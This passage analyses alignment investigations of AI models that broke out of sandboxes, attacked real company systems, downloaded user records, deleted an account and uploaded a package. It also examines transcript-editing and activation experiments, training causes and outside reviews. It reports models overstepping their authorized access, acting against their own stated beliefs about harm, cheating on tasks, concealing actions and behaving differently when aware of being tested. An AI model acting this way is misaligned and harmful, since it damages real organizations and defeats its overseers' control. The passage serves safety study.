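The figures are stronger evidence that the reminder has an effect than that the effect decays gradually. They are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 replays each. If so, the drop from 90% to 55% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), but the decline from 55% to 40% is well within sampling error. The first drop may reflect how models treat the newest message rather than a build-up of momentum, because at zero turns the reminder is the latest message and the model is replying to it directly.

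Another experiment varied the evidence that the internet was real. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the researchers edited the preceding output to include signs of a genuine server, such as real certificate details. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. If the model had been acting this way because it believed the internet was simulated, as it said, it should have done so less often when it saw signs of a genuine server.

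When the output was edited to state outright that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Strong hints had changed its behavior little, so the response resembles a threshold. But a real server wouldn't print such a statement, and the model may have taken it as a message from whoever was running the test.

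In another incident, an internal research model had broken into a real company's system and then stopped when it recognized the company's name. When the researchers resampled from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome was probably lucky. They then wrote the opening of the model's next thinking block for it:

| Opening of the thinking block | Replays in which the model backed off |
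|---|---|
| Not edited | 5.5% |
| Neutral statement | 14% |
| "The environment is simulated" | 0% |
| "The environment is real" | 100% |

The table paraphrases the inserted statements. The neutral statement serves the same purpose as a norm-matched control, because it shows how much the rate changes when the researchers insert any text at all. The rise from 14% to 100% is far too large to come from the insertion alone.

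### A test of permission, made with words

The Claude Opus 4.7 incident comes closest to the file-deleting agent. The model was looking for a fictional company's data and found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. When the researchers asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization 75% of the time. They resampled the transcript with cues about one belief or the other.

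| Edit to the transcript | Only read data | Wrote data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner saying that access isn't permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that the model's actions depended more on whether it believed the attack was authorized than on whether it believed the target was real. The evidence that authorization mattered is strong, since each clearer denial of permission reduced the attacks further. The evidence that the target's realness mattered less is weaker, because the model already described the company as real in nearly nine out of ten answers, so adding a registration record could hardly strengthen that belief. A fairer test would also have made the company look fake.

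When researchers edit the text instead of steering, the model computes its own activations from that text, so they stay within the range that text can produce. Researchers can also read the edit directly, which avoids the dispute over what a vector means. But there is no common unit for comparing edits such as registration records and a banner, so researchers can't estimate a dose-response slope. The edit also doesn't reveal which internal state it produced its effect through, and one sentence can change several beliefs at once.

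Anthropic notes other limitations. The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and another Claude model had to invent the results of later commands. Each replay also began from a transcript that already contained misbehavior, which probably makes continued misbehavior more likely than it would be from a clean start.

### Why the activation evidence was weak

The researchers also examined whether Mythos 5's activations matched its claims about a simulation. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a paragraph describing it, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

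The template lens found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had a description suggesting that the environment was real. Of the 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which the model denied any harm, 103 (4%) had descriptions that consistently mentioned rationalization.

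Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest hidden doubt. Natural language autoencoders can invent details, and the template lens scores single words, which makes its results hard to interpret. The descriptions of rationalization are also ambiguous, because a model writing an argument for continuing may produce the description "building a justification for continuing" whether or not it doubts the argument.

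The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated", which could mean either that the wallet works or that it exists outside a simulation. The assessment gives no control rate, such as how often these descriptions appear when the model is in a simulation, so a reader can't tell whether 19% is high.

Even perfect readings would not settle the causal question, because nobody changed the activations. A researcher could test it by adding a direction for doubt about the simulation at doses within its natural range. The effect may be modest, since strong hints in the text experiments raised the model's stated doubt without making its attacks rarer. But the model's stated doubt might not match its internal state, so this prediction needs testing.

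### Looking for the origin in training

Steering helped little when Anthropic tried to explain where Mythos Preview's misbehavior came from. The researchers cut transcripts just before misaligned actions and compared how the base model, trained only to predict text, and the final model continued them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behavior were more common in the final model, while destructive actions and concealment were modestly less common. On the same transcripts, emotion vectors were about equally active in the two models, and the careful personas were more active in the final model. Later training had therefore not added the positive emotions that promote destructive actions.

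In one study, researchers could rarely trace a change in behavior to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, so a feature that became more active didn't necessarily push behavior further in the same direction. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's steering effect and how much its activation had shifted. In some cases a plain text search worked better, because it found training examples that had rewarded closely related behavior.

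Anthropic looked for a cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning by changing its training rather than by steering. It compared the released model with a branch trained from the same mid-training checkpoint on more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the shared checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the branch 2.8.

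Anthropic had dropped early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and now considers that a mistake. The same change introduced a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which might on its own encourage a model to proceed without asking. The branch therefore shows that more such training reduces biased reasoning in simulated tests, but not that dropping the tasks caused the upload to PyPI. Anthropic reports no single root cause.

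### Outside reviews and later models

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's internet access was deliberate in this case.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, the institute's investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the task in simulated copies and questioned the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This agrees with the edited transcripts, in which the model's stated beliefs changed but its actions did not. Other companies' models gave similar results, so the gap between stated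 belief and action isn't unique to Claude.

Anthropic has also given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its own four incidents. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it doesn't independently test any account of what caused the break-ins.

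Anthropic's newer system cards make more use of activation readings. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores how far the readings connect an internal state to something the model did. By this measure, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

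The objection is fair, because a judge's opinion that a state shaped a choice does not measure what the model would have done without that state. Steering is one way to measure this. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its alignment tests while steering against the model's representations of being evaluated, to see whether its behavior changed.
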